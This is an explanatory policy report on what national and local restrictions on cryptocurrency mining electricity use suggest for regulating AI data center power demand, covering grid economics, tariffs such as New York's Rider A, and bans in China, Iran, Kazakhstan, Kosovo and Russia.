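# Lessons from cryptocurrency mining restrictions for governing AI data center energy use

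## How do cryptocurrency mining and AI data centers use electricity, and who decides whether they get it?

From 2018 onward, national governments, utilities and towns restricted cryptocurrency mining because of the electricity it used. Some banned it, some imposed a moratorium (a time-limited halt on new permits or connections), and others charged miners more for power. Since 2025, many of them have been writing rules on where AI data centers may be built and on what terms they may use power. An AI data center is a building of servers that mainly train AI models or run them for users. Utilities treat both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines as large loads, which are single customers whose demand is big enough to affect the utility's planning, often 20 to 100 megawatts or more. But the two differ in what they lose by switching off and in how easily they can relocate, and these differences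 affect how much of the earlier policy applies to AI data centers.

### Proof-of-work mining

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, keeps its ledger on computers around the world rather than at a bank. A guessing contest called proof-of-work determines who may add each new batch of transactions, or "block". A miner gathers pending transactions, attaches an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins and collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the users' transaction fees. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and guesses again. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes this as brute-force trial and error, which is why miners invest so heavily in computing power. In late November 2026, the network was making about a billion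 trillion guesses a second.

The Bitcoin software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, it compares the time they took with the target and adjusts the mining difficulty by the ratio between the two. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) records a fall and then a rise within a month. Blocks took an average of 11 minutes and 1 second in the period ending November 14, and the difficulty fell by 9.13%. In the next period they took an average of 9 minutes and 18 seconds, and the difficulty rose by 7.61%.

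Bitcoin has no fixed electricity requirement, and closing mines in one place raises the earnings of miners everywhere else. If a government shut down a fifth of the world's mining machines overnight, blocks would arrive every 12.5 minutes instead of every ten until the network next adjusted its mining difficulty. Mining would then become a fifth easier, and blocks would again arrive every ten minutes. The same number of new coins would go to the remaining machines, so each would earn 25% more bitcoin than before. Payments would keep clearing, but the network would be cheaper to attack because less computing power would protect it.

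### Training and running AI models

AI computing has no equivalent of the difficulty adjustment, so when a fifth of the servers stop, the people who relied on them get less done.

Training sets a model's internal numbers by running huge amounts of data through it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, reports that a training job typically keeps thousands of specialized chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months. Its hourly demand is large and fairly steady, like a factory's. Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests, so its demand rises and falls with users' activity over the day and the week, and jumps with events. The review calls live inference "effectively non-dispatchable", meaning that a grid operator cannot schedule it up or down.

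The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reported that power use at AI data centers repeatedly swung by more than 50% of rated capacity within one second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes such swings to training, where many chips work in step, and describes inference as smooth, whereas the IEA attributes them to both training and inference. These swings don't show up on a monthly bill, but they can strain nearby grid equipment unless the site has batteries to absorb them. The size of AI training sites adds to the difficulty. According to *From Barrier to Bridge*, data centers from before the AI boom were typically under 100 megawatts, while AI training sites range from hundreds of megawatts to 10,000.

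It is less clear how far AI data centers can cut their electricity use on request. A 2024 Axios article, *AI operators could literally follow Bitcoin miners to power sources*, suggested that training could probably pause much as mining does, but that inference would be far more sensitive to downtime. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) used a record of real training, inference and development jobs on a large chip cluster, and concluded that no single percentage describes a site's flexibility. Grid planners need to know how many megawatts the site can cut, for how long and how reliably. The record contained no power-meter readings, so the paper's electrical figures come from a model.

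### How much electricity each uses

A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures the rate of electricity use. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a one-megawatt load consumes in an hour. Load factor is average use divided by peak use. A site with a 100 MW peak and a 95% load factor consumes 100 MW × 0.95 × 8,760 hours, or 832,200 MWh a year. At a 60% load factor, the same site would consume 525,600 MWh, but the utility would need the same wires and transformers to cover its peak.

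Bitcoin mining was using about 190 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) a year in December 2025, according to preliminary University of Cambridge research presented at a conference and reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The estimate is based largely on a survey of companies with a little over half of the world's mining capacity. Cambridge's earlier published figure was 138 TWh, about 0.5% of world electricity consumption.

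Data centers of every kind used 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA projects about 950 TWh in 2030. The AI share is harder to isolate. The research firm Gartner put AI servers at roughly 20% of data center power in 2025 and 31% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. A fifth of the IEA's 2025 total is about 97 TWh, excluding the cooling those servers need. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30,000 MW, including overheads. Running every chip at full power for a year would use 263 TWh, which is certainly higher than actual use. Bitcoin and AI therefore probably used amounts of electricity of the same order of magnitude in 2025. Consumption by AI-focused data centers grew faster, rising 50% in 2025, compared with 38% over eighteen months for Bitcoin.

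### What a megawatt-hour earns

Miners quote their income as "hashprice", the expected daily revenue per unit of guessing speed. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula as new coins and fees per block, times blocks per day, times the price of bitcoin, divided by the speed of the whole network. Miners can use hashprice to calculate the highest electricity price at which a machine covers its power bill.

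A machine's efficiency is the energy it needs for a trillion guesses (a terahash), in joules. Since a watt is one joule per second, a machine that needs 13.5 joules per terahash draws 13.5 watts for each terahash per second of speed. Over 24 hours that is 0.024 × 13.5, or 0.324 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In general:

Break-even price per kWh = revenue per terahash per second per day ÷ (0.024 × joules per terahash)

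Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reported that miners earned $19.04 a day per thousand terahashes per second on December 6, 2026, or $0.01904 for one. A recent machine, the Antminer S21 XP, uses 0.324 kWh a day for each terahash per second, so it breaks even at an electricity price of 5.9 cents per kWh, or $59 per MWh. An older model that needs 23 joules per terahash breaks even at about 3.5 cents. These limits leave out repairs, extra cooling and the price of the machine. They also change quickly. Miners earned $25.93 on November 29, which puts the limits for the same two machines at 8.0 and 4.7 cents.

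With margins this thin, a modest change in electricity price can determine whether a machine runs. At December's hashprice, a miner paying 3 cents per kWh who faced a 2-cent surcharge would turn off older machines and keep newer ones running. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, already plans around this behavior. Its March 2025 forecast assumed that mines would drop to about 5% of their maximum load once power cost more than $80.26 per MWh, according to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025). The same paper warns against counting on a fixed reduction, because a mine already shut down by low bitcoin prices has no load left to cut.

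AI computing earns far more than cryptocurrency mining from the same power. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimated in September that companies renting out AI computing took in a median of $941 per MWh, compared with $113 to $179 for mining with recent machines. AI developers can earn even more. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1,900 MW of computing and over $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025, which works out to roughly $1,200 per MWh. Tunguz, in *Revenue per megawatt*, quotes an analyst's figure of up to $50 million per megawatt in 2026 for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, or about $5,700 per MWh if that is a year's revenue.

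These revenue figures don't subtract costs. AI chips are very expensive, and at Bitdeer, which had the highest AI revenue per MWh in TheEnergyMag's comparison, the AI cloud business reported costs above its revenue. But once an operator has bought the chips, the decision to run them in a given hour depends on whether that hour's revenue exceeds its power bill. ERCOT's $80 threshold is less than a tenth of the median AI cloud revenue per MWh. A power price that makes miners shut down would give AI operators little reason to do the same, so a grid operator that wants AI load to fall during a shortage will probably need a contract or an order.

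### The two loads side by side

AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines differ in investment as well as revenue. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* reports construction costs per megawatt roughly ten times as high for AI as for mining. The only jobs figures are estimates from Matt Schultz, who runs the mining company CleanSpark. He estimates that a mine employs about one worker per 10 MW, rising to about eight after conversion to AI.

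| | Proof-of-work mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per MW (CryptoSlate) | $0.7 million to $1 million | $8 million to $15 million |
| Jobs per 10 MW (Schultz) | About 1 | About 8 |
| Interruption | Tolerates it; the miner loses the revenue for that time | Training can probably pause, with costly chips idle; live inference cannot pause without cutting off users |
| Buildings and network links (TheEnergyMag) | Basic buildings and simple connections | Advanced cooling, sophisticated networking, often new fiber |
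| Ease of moving (George and colleagues) | High: owners can ship the machines | Lower for the site, but operators can route computing to other sites |
| Chips (George and colleagues) | For Bitcoin, specialized chips; for some other coins, general-purpose graphics processors | Versatile processors that operators can redeploy |

By Schultz's ratio, a 100 MW site would employ about 10 people as a mine or 80 as an AI data center. Both numbers are small for that much power, so jobs alone give a town little basis for judging either project. Capital matters more, because an owner who has invested $1 billion in a 100 MW building has a strong reason to stay, while a miner can leave within weeks. Some miners now host AI servers on their old sites, which makes the two industries harder to separate.

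### Who decides

In the United States, where much of this policy comes from, four kinds of institution share the decision about whether a cryptocurrency mine or AI data center gets electricity.

The local utility, usually a monopoly, owns the wires, studies each request for power and offers terms. A state regulator, often called a public utility commission, approves the prices and conditions of privately owned utilities. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives mostly set their own through a council or an elected board, so a small town with its own utility can sometimes act within weeks. The state legislature writes and can change the laws that bind the commission. Texas Senate Bill 6, for example, set reliability requirements for large loads. The local planning board controls land use through zoning, building permits and noise limits, but has no say over power. A project needs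 both a site and a connection, so a refusal of either can stop it. Above the states, a federal commission regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. In many other countries, a national ministry or a state-owned utility holds most of these powers.

In exchange for its monopoly, a utility has a duty to serve, which means it must supply anyone in its area who meets the standard terms. But it can require a large customer to pay for new equipment and to wait until the grid can carry the load safely.

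Regulators normally base electricity prices on the cost of service. They let the utility collect enough to cover its operating expenses, taxes and depreciation, plus an allowed return on its investment. They then divide that total among rate classes, which are groups of customers who pay under the same price schedule, such as households, small businesses and heavy industry. Each class's share depends on how much energy it uses, how much it adds to the system's peak demand and how many customers it has. Regulators can therefore create a new class for miners or data centers as part of ordinary rate-setting, provided that the different treatment does not amount to undue discrimination.

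Large customers usually pay one charge for energy and another for their peak demand, so the demand charge adds less per MWh when their load factor is higher. At $15 per kilowatt per month, a 100 MW customer owes $18 million a year in demand charges, or about $22 per MWh at a 95% load factor and $34 at 60%. Steady customers also spread fixed costs over more sales, and the IEA notes that predictable demand can lower prices for everyone on a system with spare capacity.

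If a customer leaves early or never arrives, someone else must pay for the equipment the utility bought to serve it. For example, if a utility spends $60 million on equipment for one site, plans to recover it evenly over 30 years and loses the customer after five, $50 million remains unpaid. Cryptocurrency mines pose this risk because they are cheap to abandon. AI data centers pose it because they fill up with servers gradually and, as the IEA observes, their developers often request larger connections at first than they need.

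Requests for power go into an interconnection queue, the ordered list of projects waiting for study and connection. A developer states how many megawatts it wants and when. Engineers then model whether the grid can carry the load, estimate the cost of upgrades and say who should pay. The developer then signs an agreement and usually posts a deposit. Where applying costs little, developers can file for the same project in several places, and planners struggle to tell which requests are real. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* describes paths that two large regional grid operators, PJM and MISO, have proposed for customers that accept managed or flexible service. Some American developers are instead planning their own gas-fired power plants. According to the IEA, about a fifth of those projects have begun clearing land or building, and a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than a data center's load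 to serve it reliably.

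## Why did national governments ban or tax cryptocurrency mining?

Governments that restricted cryptocurrency mining gave five reasons. Some were short of electricity, and some sold power below cost and did not want miners to collect the subsidy. Others cited carbon emissions or the loss of control over money that moves outside the banking system. The fifth reason was that mining has little value for the economy, which China's government wrote into its ban and the White House used to argue for a tax that Congress never passed. Iran, Kazakhstan, Kosovo and Russia mostly cited electricity shortages and subsidized power.

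### China: financial risk, then energy and low value

China's first order against cryptocurrency mining in 2021 came from the government of coal-rich Inner Mongolia, as part of its plan to meet the region's energy-consumption targets for 2021 to 2025. The notice, issued on March 9, closed the region's existing cryptocurrency mines by April and ruled out approving new ones, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021).

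The national government acted on May 21 and gave a different reason. Vice-Premier Liu He was chairing a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, which oversees banking and markets. The official account, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), includes the call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" in a sentence about financial risk, alongside the reform of small banks, and does not connect mining with electricity or emissions. Five days later, a Bloomberg story in Fortune, *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021), reported that officials were also motivated by concern that mining was increasing demand for coal in some areas, which encouraged illegal and dangerous extraction.

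The main mining provinces then issued their own orders. George and colleagues date these to June 9 in Xinjiang, June 12 in Yunnan and June 18 in Sichuan, where officials told electricity companies to stop supplying mines immediately.

The full legal basis came in a notice from the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and ten other bodies, dated September 3 and published on September 24. This time the reasons were energy use, carbon emissions and low value. *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), a summary by the state news agency, Xinhua, states that mining "contributes little to the economy". The planning agency also protected big data and cloud computing by telling officials to distinguish them from mining, and it barred anyone from promoting mining as part of the digital economy.

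The notice did not make mining a crime. Instead, the agency cut off what mines needed:

- It added mining to its list of industries "to be eliminated", which closed the sector to new investment and bank credit.
- It prohibited power companies from supplying mines. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) notes that the ban covered private lines as well as the grid, and singled out small hydropower companies.
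- It added 0.30 yuan per kWh, nearly 5 US cents, to the price that existing mines paid while they wound down. Provinces could charge more: Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan.
- It made the prevention of new mines part of how Beijing assesses local governments on saving energy.

Courts added to the pressure by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In one Beijing case, a company sought 5.3 million yuan for mining income lost to power failures. The court held the contract void, partly because the Civil Code requires people to conserve resources. The Supreme People's Court later published the case as a model for other judges.

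Regulators also had to stop miners from passing off their operations as ordinary data centers. In *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) told data center operators to check their sites and sign a pledge not to mine. An operator that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record.

It is hard to tell which of these reasons mattered most. The financial committee gave a financial reason and the planning agency gave a planning one, so the stated reasons partly reflect who wrote them. Emissions alone would not obviously justify singling out small hydropower plants. Cutting off miners there could reduce emissions if the freed hydropower replaced coal elsewhere, but some of these plants may have had no other buyer. A government that considered mining worthless, or wanted the power for factories,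 would have had less reason to distinguish between clean and dirty power. 环球网's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, a Chinese press article, fits that interpretation. It justifies the ban as a way to send electricity to the "real economy", where it would yield more industrial output and prevent job losses from power shortages.

China's ban is still in force, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the central bank and seven other authorities restated it on February 6, 2026, in a notice that otherwise deals with finance. Mining has resumed anyway. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, published in November 2025, put China's share of world mining at 14%, up from zero in 2021. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that people there mine with power because much of it cannot be sent to other provinces, and a source at a mining machine maker pointed to local governments that had built more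 data centers than they could fill. A power shortage is a weak argument for the ban in such places, and local officials have less reason to enforce it. George and colleagues nonetheless estimate that the ban cut China's electricity use by 0.59%, though miners moving abroad cancelled about a third of the global effect.

### Iran: subsidized power and summer blackouts

Iran first tried to charge miners a fair price for electricity. Its subsidized electricity is among the cheapest in the world, so a miner who pays the household rate produces bitcoin partly at public expense. In July 2019, a government commission agreed to base miners' rates on the price of exported electricity, the Financial Tribune reported. In August, the cabinet recognized mining as an industry, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran’s Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations*. Miners could then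 register, obtain a license and pay the export rate.

The export price is a sensible benchmark because it is roughly what the country gives up by selling the power at home. But by summer 2020 the government had cut the tariff for registered miners by 47%, according to the Middle East Institute. It then raised the tariff, and from April 2021 licensed miners paid 16,574 rials per kWh, four times the original rate, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Iran Shuts Down More Illegal Crypto Farms, Bringing Total to Over 5,300*. That article converts the price to $0.39 using the official exchange rate, which greatly overstated the value of the rial.

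Most miners in Iran never registered. When blackouts hit major cities in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until September 22. He said licensed mines used 300 MW and unlicensed ones around 2,000 MW, according to CoinDesk's *Iran Bans All Crypto Mining for the Summer* (2021). The ban added little because unlicensed mines were already illegal. The licensed ones had already shut down voluntarily, according to a BBC report carried in Public Radio of Armenia's *Iran bans cryptocurrency mining for four months after blackouts*. Rouhani said the main cause of the blackouts was drought, which had reduced hydropower.

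In June 2022, Iran's energy ministry said it would cut power to all 118 licensed mining centers, the third halt in a year, as Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges* reported. By then, a license was a poor bargain because licensed miners paid more for electricity and the government knew where to cut off their supply. Hidden mines paid the household rate and often kept running.

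By July 2025, the state grid company, Tavanir, was attributing about 5% of national consumption and up to 20% of the power deficit to mining, according to Iran International. These figures imply that the deficit was at least a quarter of consumption, and that closing every mine would have eliminated at most a fifth of the deficit. Tavanir's best evidence for the scale of illegal mining came from an internet outage during the conflict with Israel, when national demand dropped by 2,400 MW. The company attributed the whole drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. About 2.7 kilowatts per machine is plausible, but a wartime internet outage would also have idled offices and other businesses.

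A Tavanir official called it "illegal and unethical" to mine on days of high demand, objecting to the timing and the unpaid cost. Iran's officials did not claim that mining was worthless, and in August 2022 the government adopted rules that covered power and fuel for miners and let businesses pay for imports in cryptocurrency, as Central Banking's *Iran legalises crypto for imports* reported. Iran's leaders, under sanctions, saw cryptocurrency as a way to pay foreign suppliers, whereas China's leaders saw a threat to financial control.

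Licensed mining remains legal in Iran, but parliament is now trying to increase the penalties for unlicensed mining. On December 2, 2026, members approved the first article of a bill on the theft of utilities, according to the Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Anyone who mines with unauthorized electricity, gas or other fuel would pay two to four times the cost of what they used and lose their machines, and repeat offenders could go to prison.

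### Kazakhstan, Kosovo and Russia: not enough power

Kazakhstan is an example of how large customers can strain a power system when they arrive quickly. Many miners moved there from China in 2021 for its cheap coal power, and demand soon outgrew supply. The government had already amended the tax code in June 2021 to charge miners 1 tenge per kWh, about a quarter of a US cent, from January 2022, but this was too little to drive many away. In late January 2022, after a major power failure, the grid operator cut miners off altogether.

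Kazakhstan amended its tax law again in July 2022, replacing the flat charge with a scale that rose to 25 tenge, or about 5 cents. Miners who bought the cheapest power paid the highest rate, so the tax recovered some of what they gained from low prices. The Law on Digital Assets of February 2023 allowed mining to continue but required licenses and limited miners' access to the national grid. They could buy electricity from it only when there was a surplus, and only through a central auction.

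Kosovo banned cryptocurrency mining as an emergency measure. In December 2021, after a breakdown at its largest coal-fired plant, the country was importing power at very high prices and declared a 60-day state of emergency. On January 4, 2022, Economy Minister Artane Rizvanolli announced the ban on all mining, and police began to seize machines. The government cited the power shortage, but free electricity was also part of the problem. Much of the mining took place in the Serb-majority north, where residents had not paid for electricity since the war of the late 1990s.

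Russia both legalized and restricted mining in 2024. A federal law in August allowed registered companies to mine. In December, a government decree banned mining until March 2031 in six North Caucasus republics and the four partly occupied Ukrainian regions that Russia claims. In parts of Siberia, the decree banned mining only in winter, when heating raises electricity demand. In April 2025, the government made the ban year-round in the south of Irkutsk region. The official reason for the restrictions was a shortage of power in the affected areas. President Vladimir Putin had warned in July 2024 that uncontrolled mining could cause blackouts.

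The regional bans were still in force in August 2026. In banned regions, reports of unusually high household electricity use go to the tax service and prosecutors, according to *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

Authorities target mining at household rates because those rates can be far below what miners should pay. A court in the Amur region, in Russia's far east, sentenced a farmer to 18 months of compulsory labor for deceiving the power company about his commercial use of its electricity. He had run 43 mining machines on a relative's land at the residential tariff. Хоменко (2026), in *За майнинг по льготному тарифу амурчанин отработает 1,5 года и возместит энергокомпании*, reports that he paid 705,500 rubles and should have paid 5.7 million more. He therefore paid about 11% of the correct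 price.

Russia's competition regulator has since turned to larger operators. In September 2026 it drafted a bill to stop the owners of mining sites from also generating or transmitting electricity, according to RuNews24.ru's *Конец нелегальному майнингу* (2026). The regulator wants to prevent them from passing their costs on to other customers.

### Two proposals that failed

Some members of the European Parliament tried to restrict proof-of-work through the rules for selling cryptocurrencies. Their clause in the draft Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation would have barred anyone from offering a cryptocurrency in the EU unless its method of verifying transactions met minimum environmental standards. The economic affairs committee rejected the clause on March 14, 2022. The final regulation, adopted in 2023, requires companies to disclose the climate effects of the verification methods.

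Supporters of the measure wanted to reduce emissions. Unlike a national mining ban, it would have covered coins sold in Europe wherever they were mined, so miners could not have escaped it by moving their machines.

In the United States, the Biden administration proposed an excise tax on miners' electricity in March 2023. The rate would have been 10% of the cost of the electricity in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% after that, and the tax would also have applied to miners who generated their own power. The Treasury argued that mining harmed the environment, raised prices for others on the same grid and created risks for utilities because miners could easily leave. In May, the White House Council of Economic Advisers also argued that mining did not bring the economic benefits of other businesses that use as much electricity, and that the wider social benefits of cryptocurrencies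 had yet to appear. Congress left the tax out of that spring's budget deal and never enacted it, although the administration proposed it again in 2024.

A percentage tax charges miners less per kWh when their power is cheaper, even if it may be cheap because of a subsidy. Kazakhstan's levy does the opposite. At a 30% tax rate, a miner who pays 3 cents per kWh owes 0.9 cents in tax, and one who pays 6 cents owes 1.8 cents.

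### Which reasons apply to AI data centers

| Government | Measure | Main reasons given | Low value as an open reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National ban, 2021 | Financial risk in May; energy use and emissions in September | Yes, in the September notice |
| Iran | Licenses and special tariff from 2019; repeated shutdowns from 2021 | Subsidized power, shortage | No |
| Kazakhstan | Levy from 2022; surplus grid power only from 2023 | Shortage, cheap power | No |
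| Kosovo | Emergency ban, January 2022 | Shortage | No |
| Russia | Regional and seasonal bans from 2025 | Shortage | No |
| European Parliament | Clause rejected in 2022 | Emissions | No |
| United States | Tax proposed in 2023, never enacted | Emissions, other customers' bills, risk to utilities | Yes, from White House economists |

Of the reasons for restricting mining, power shortage applies most easily to AI data centers, because a grid that is short of 300 MW can recover it by cutting off any customer that uses that much. But Iran and Kosovo needed to reduce demand within days, and cryptocurrency mines can shut down far more easily than live AI services. AI developers mostly ask for capacity that utilities have not yet built, so governments can set conditions before the data centers start using power. Kazakhstan's experience is the closest to this situation. Its rule that miners may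 use only surplus power would be much harder on an AI company, because its expensive chips would sit idle whenever the surplus ran out.

Subsidized prices explain much of what happened in Iran, and they have no close equivalent in AI. A miner can hide 43 machines on a farm and pay the residential rate. A company that wants 100 MW has to negotiate with the utility, which then knows whom it is supplying and can set the price accordingly. An AI data center therefore resembles one of Iran's licensed mines, which were easy to find, charge and disconnect. Other customers can still end up subsidizing the data center if its developer leaves early, but a better contract would address that, just as a price that all miners actually paid would have addressed the problem in Iran.

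The emissions argument applies to both mining and AI, since a power plant emits the same amount whether its electricity runs a mine or a language model. George and colleagues point out that both industries need electricity around the clock, which often comes from fossil-fuel plants when demand rises. Yet a tax high enough to close mines might barely affect AI. The proposed American tax would have added $12 per MWh to power that costs $40. That $12 is 7% to 11% of the revenue per MWh of a mine with recent machines in TheEnergyMag's September 2026 estimates, and 1.3% of the median revenue per MWh of companies that rent out AI computing.

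The concern about financial control has little bearing on AI data centers, which do not issue money or move it across borders. The argument that mining has little value does not easily apply to AI either, because governments disagreed about the value of mining itself. China called it nearly useless, Iran licensed it as an industry, and Norway's government cited its small benefit to society when it proposed a halt to new mining centers in 2025. China's planning agency also favored cloud computing in the same notice that condemned mining. A government that wanted to restrict AI data centers for having little value would have to make a new case about AI.

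## How did towns and utilities pause mining or charge it more?

Towns and local utilities restricted cryptocurrency mining mainly to protect their other customers' bills. In upstate New York and central Washington State, publicly owned utilities sold hydropower for a few cents per kWh, and miners asked for more of it than the utilities could easily supply. Local officials paused new connections and then set new prices. They also had to decide whether the rules would apply only to miners or to any customer with the same kind of dense, steady load, which would include AI data centers.

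### Plattsburgh: a quota of cheap power

Plattsburgh, a New York city of about 20,000 people, owns its electric utility and buys a fixed amount of hydropower under an agreement from the 1950s. In Tom's Hardware's *Plattsburgh Puts Its Foot Down On Commercial Cryptomining Operations*, then-mayor Colin Read gives the quota as 104 MW at $4.50 per MWh. The city hoped to pay about $32 per MWh for power beyond the quota, but on the spot market it could pay 50 to 100 times the usual price at the worst times of year.

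The utility spread the cost of the extra power over every kWh it sold, so everyone's bill rose when the city went over:

Average price = (quota × hydropower price + excess × market price) ÷ total load

The city had two commercial mines, which drew 11 MW and 0.2 MW. Suppose that all the other customers together use exactly 104 MW in a cold hour. The mines then bring the total to 115.2 MW:

(104 × $4.50 + 11.2 × $32) ÷ 115.2 = $7.17 per MWh

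Buying 11.2 MW at the market price instead of the hydropower price costs an extra $308 an hour, which raises the cost of power by 59% for everyone. The mines use about 10% of the electricity, so they pay $30 of the extra cost and the other customers pay $278. At a spot price of $225 per MWh, or 50 times the hydropower price, the average cost of power would reach almost $26 per MWh.

The same mines would not raise anyone's bill in summer, when residents typically use less than half the quota. In winter, many residents heat with electricity, and an extra heater pushes the city over its quota just as a mining machine does. Anyone who blames the mines for the whole excess is therefore assuming that residents had a prior claim to the cheap power.

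The formula's results are close to the actual figures for January 2018. For a full month above the quota, it gives an extra cost of about $229,000 and an increase of $2.67 per MWh, or 6% of the residential price of 4.5 cents per kWh. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) reports an extra cost of over $200,000 and an increase of over 6% in the average residential bill.

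Some customers' bills rose much more. Plattsburgh residents paid $10 to $30 more a month that winter, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Power-sucking Bitcoin mines spark backlash*. One man told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that his bill, which rarely exceeded $70 even in winter, reached $170 in February. At $32 per MWh, the mines cannot account for all of that increase. Heavy electric heating and high spot prices probably explain much of the rest, although Read said cold weather was not to blame.

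On March 15, 2018, the city council voted unanimously to halt new commercial mining for up to 18 months. The moratorium applied to mining specifically, not to large or dense loads in general. The two existing mines could continue but not expand, and the council could make exceptions for companies that had already invested heavily. Read said he could not make the miners pay the whole surcharge, even though they had offered to.

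Jobs were part of the argument from the start. Read told Seven Days that mining was "an industry of dubious ability to create jobs". CoinDesk's *After Short-Lived Ban, City in Upstate NY Is Still Reckoning With Crypto* (2022) gives job and power figures for the city's two largest power users. Mold-Rite Plastics employed about 450 people and used 5 MW, or about 90 jobs per megawatt. The mining company Coinmint employed fewer than 10 people at a 10 MW site, or less than one job per megawatt.

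### New York's order on dense loads

On the day of Plattsburgh's vote, the state's Public Service Commission gave the city a way to charge miners for the extra power. An association of 36 municipal utilities, including Plattsburgh's, had asked for a new set of terms called Rider A. The utilities complained about cryptocurrency miners, but they wrote the rider for "high density load" customers. It applied to a customer that met three conditions:

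- Its equipment used more than 250 kWh per square foot per year.
- Its maximum demand exceeded 300 kilowatts.
- It did not qualify for a state program that gave employers cheap hydropower. Existing businesses had to create at least 50 jobs per megawatt to qualify.

A load of 250 kWh per square foot per year averages 28.5 watts per square foot. Apart from one customer that had cheap power under the jobs program, the existing customer with the highest use per square foot was a packaging company, at about 150 kWh per year. A 1 MW computing site that runs constantly in a 10,000-square-foot building uses 876 kWh per square foot per year, whether it mines bitcoin or trains AI models. Neither business would be likely to qualify for the exemption, because at 50 jobs per megawatt, a 10 MW site would need 500 workers. Matt Schultz estimates that a mine converted to AI would employ about eight.

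Under Rider A, dense customers paid the ordinary rates for everything except purchased power, which was billed through a separate charge covering the additional power the utility bought to serve them. In the cold hour described above, the mines would pay $32 per MWh for their 11.2 MW, and everyone else's supply would cost $4.50 again.

The commission also protected the utilities against customers who might leave. A dense customer had to pay the full cost of any grid upgrade in advance, and the utility refunded the money annually over ten years. Each refund was one-tenth of the upfront payment or the amount the customer paid that year for everything except power supply, whichever was lower. A miner who paid $1 million for an upgrade and left after three years would get back at most $300,000. The customer also had to provide a deposit or letter of credit worth two months' bills.

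The commission's main reason was that customers with dense electrical loads could be expensive for a small system to serve. The utilities estimated that one new 5 MW customer in the village of Akron would raise average power costs by 54% and residential bills by about 30%.

But the commissioners also considered local benefit. They justified acting without the normal comment period partly because dense customers shifted costs to others "while providing no general benefit". Fortune's *Bitcoin Miners Can Now Be Charged Extra for Electricity* (2018) reported that miners accounted for as much as 33% of some municipal utilities' demand, without matching economic benefits. The cost of extra power was enough to justify the higher price, but the exemption depended on local benefit. An exempt employer could receive its own allocation of cheap hydropower, so it would not necessarily push a town over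 its quota, but the state awarded that allocation based on jobs. Two equally dense customers could therefore pay very different prices because one employed more people.

### What happened in Plattsburgh afterwards

The council ended the moratorium in February 2019, seven months early, by a vote of 5 to 1. Councilor Patrick McFarlin cited Rider A and the city's new safety rules, according to WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium*. The city had also moved to limit noise and to make miners reuse their waste heat. Ryan Brienza, who ran the small mining company Zafra, did not expect a rush of new miners, because falling cryptocurrency prices had reduced interest.

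Zafra complied with the new rules and by 2022 was building a 2 MW site. Coinmint sued the city over a security deposit of about $1 million and moved most of its computing to a former aluminum smelter in Massena, another New York town with cheap power, where it reportedly ran 80 MW. The state commission had approved special cryptocurrency rates for Massena in July 2018. It required the town's utility to set aside any significant new revenue from miners for its customers' benefit, according to Talk of the Sound's *PSC Approves New Cryptocurrency Electricity Rates for Upstate Utility* (2018).

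Coinmint kept a 10 MW site in Plattsburgh, almost as much power as the city's two mines together had drawn in 2018. The new rules changed who paid for the extra power, but mining continued. Read and his successor, Christopher Rosenquest, told CoinDesk that complaints about very high bills had stopped. But the co-owner of a board game shop said his monthly bill had been at most $50 before the miners came and was now over $200. Four years of other changes could also have raised his bill. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimates the effect of mining on bills across upstate New York.

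Rosenquest saw some value in the mines because they bought cheap power that the city would otherwise leave unused. But he worried that they would take electricity that a better employer, such as a cannabis grower, might want later. Rider A does not address that concern, because a miner who pays the full cost of extra power can still use the capacity that the next applicant needs.

### Chelan County: from dense loads to miners and back

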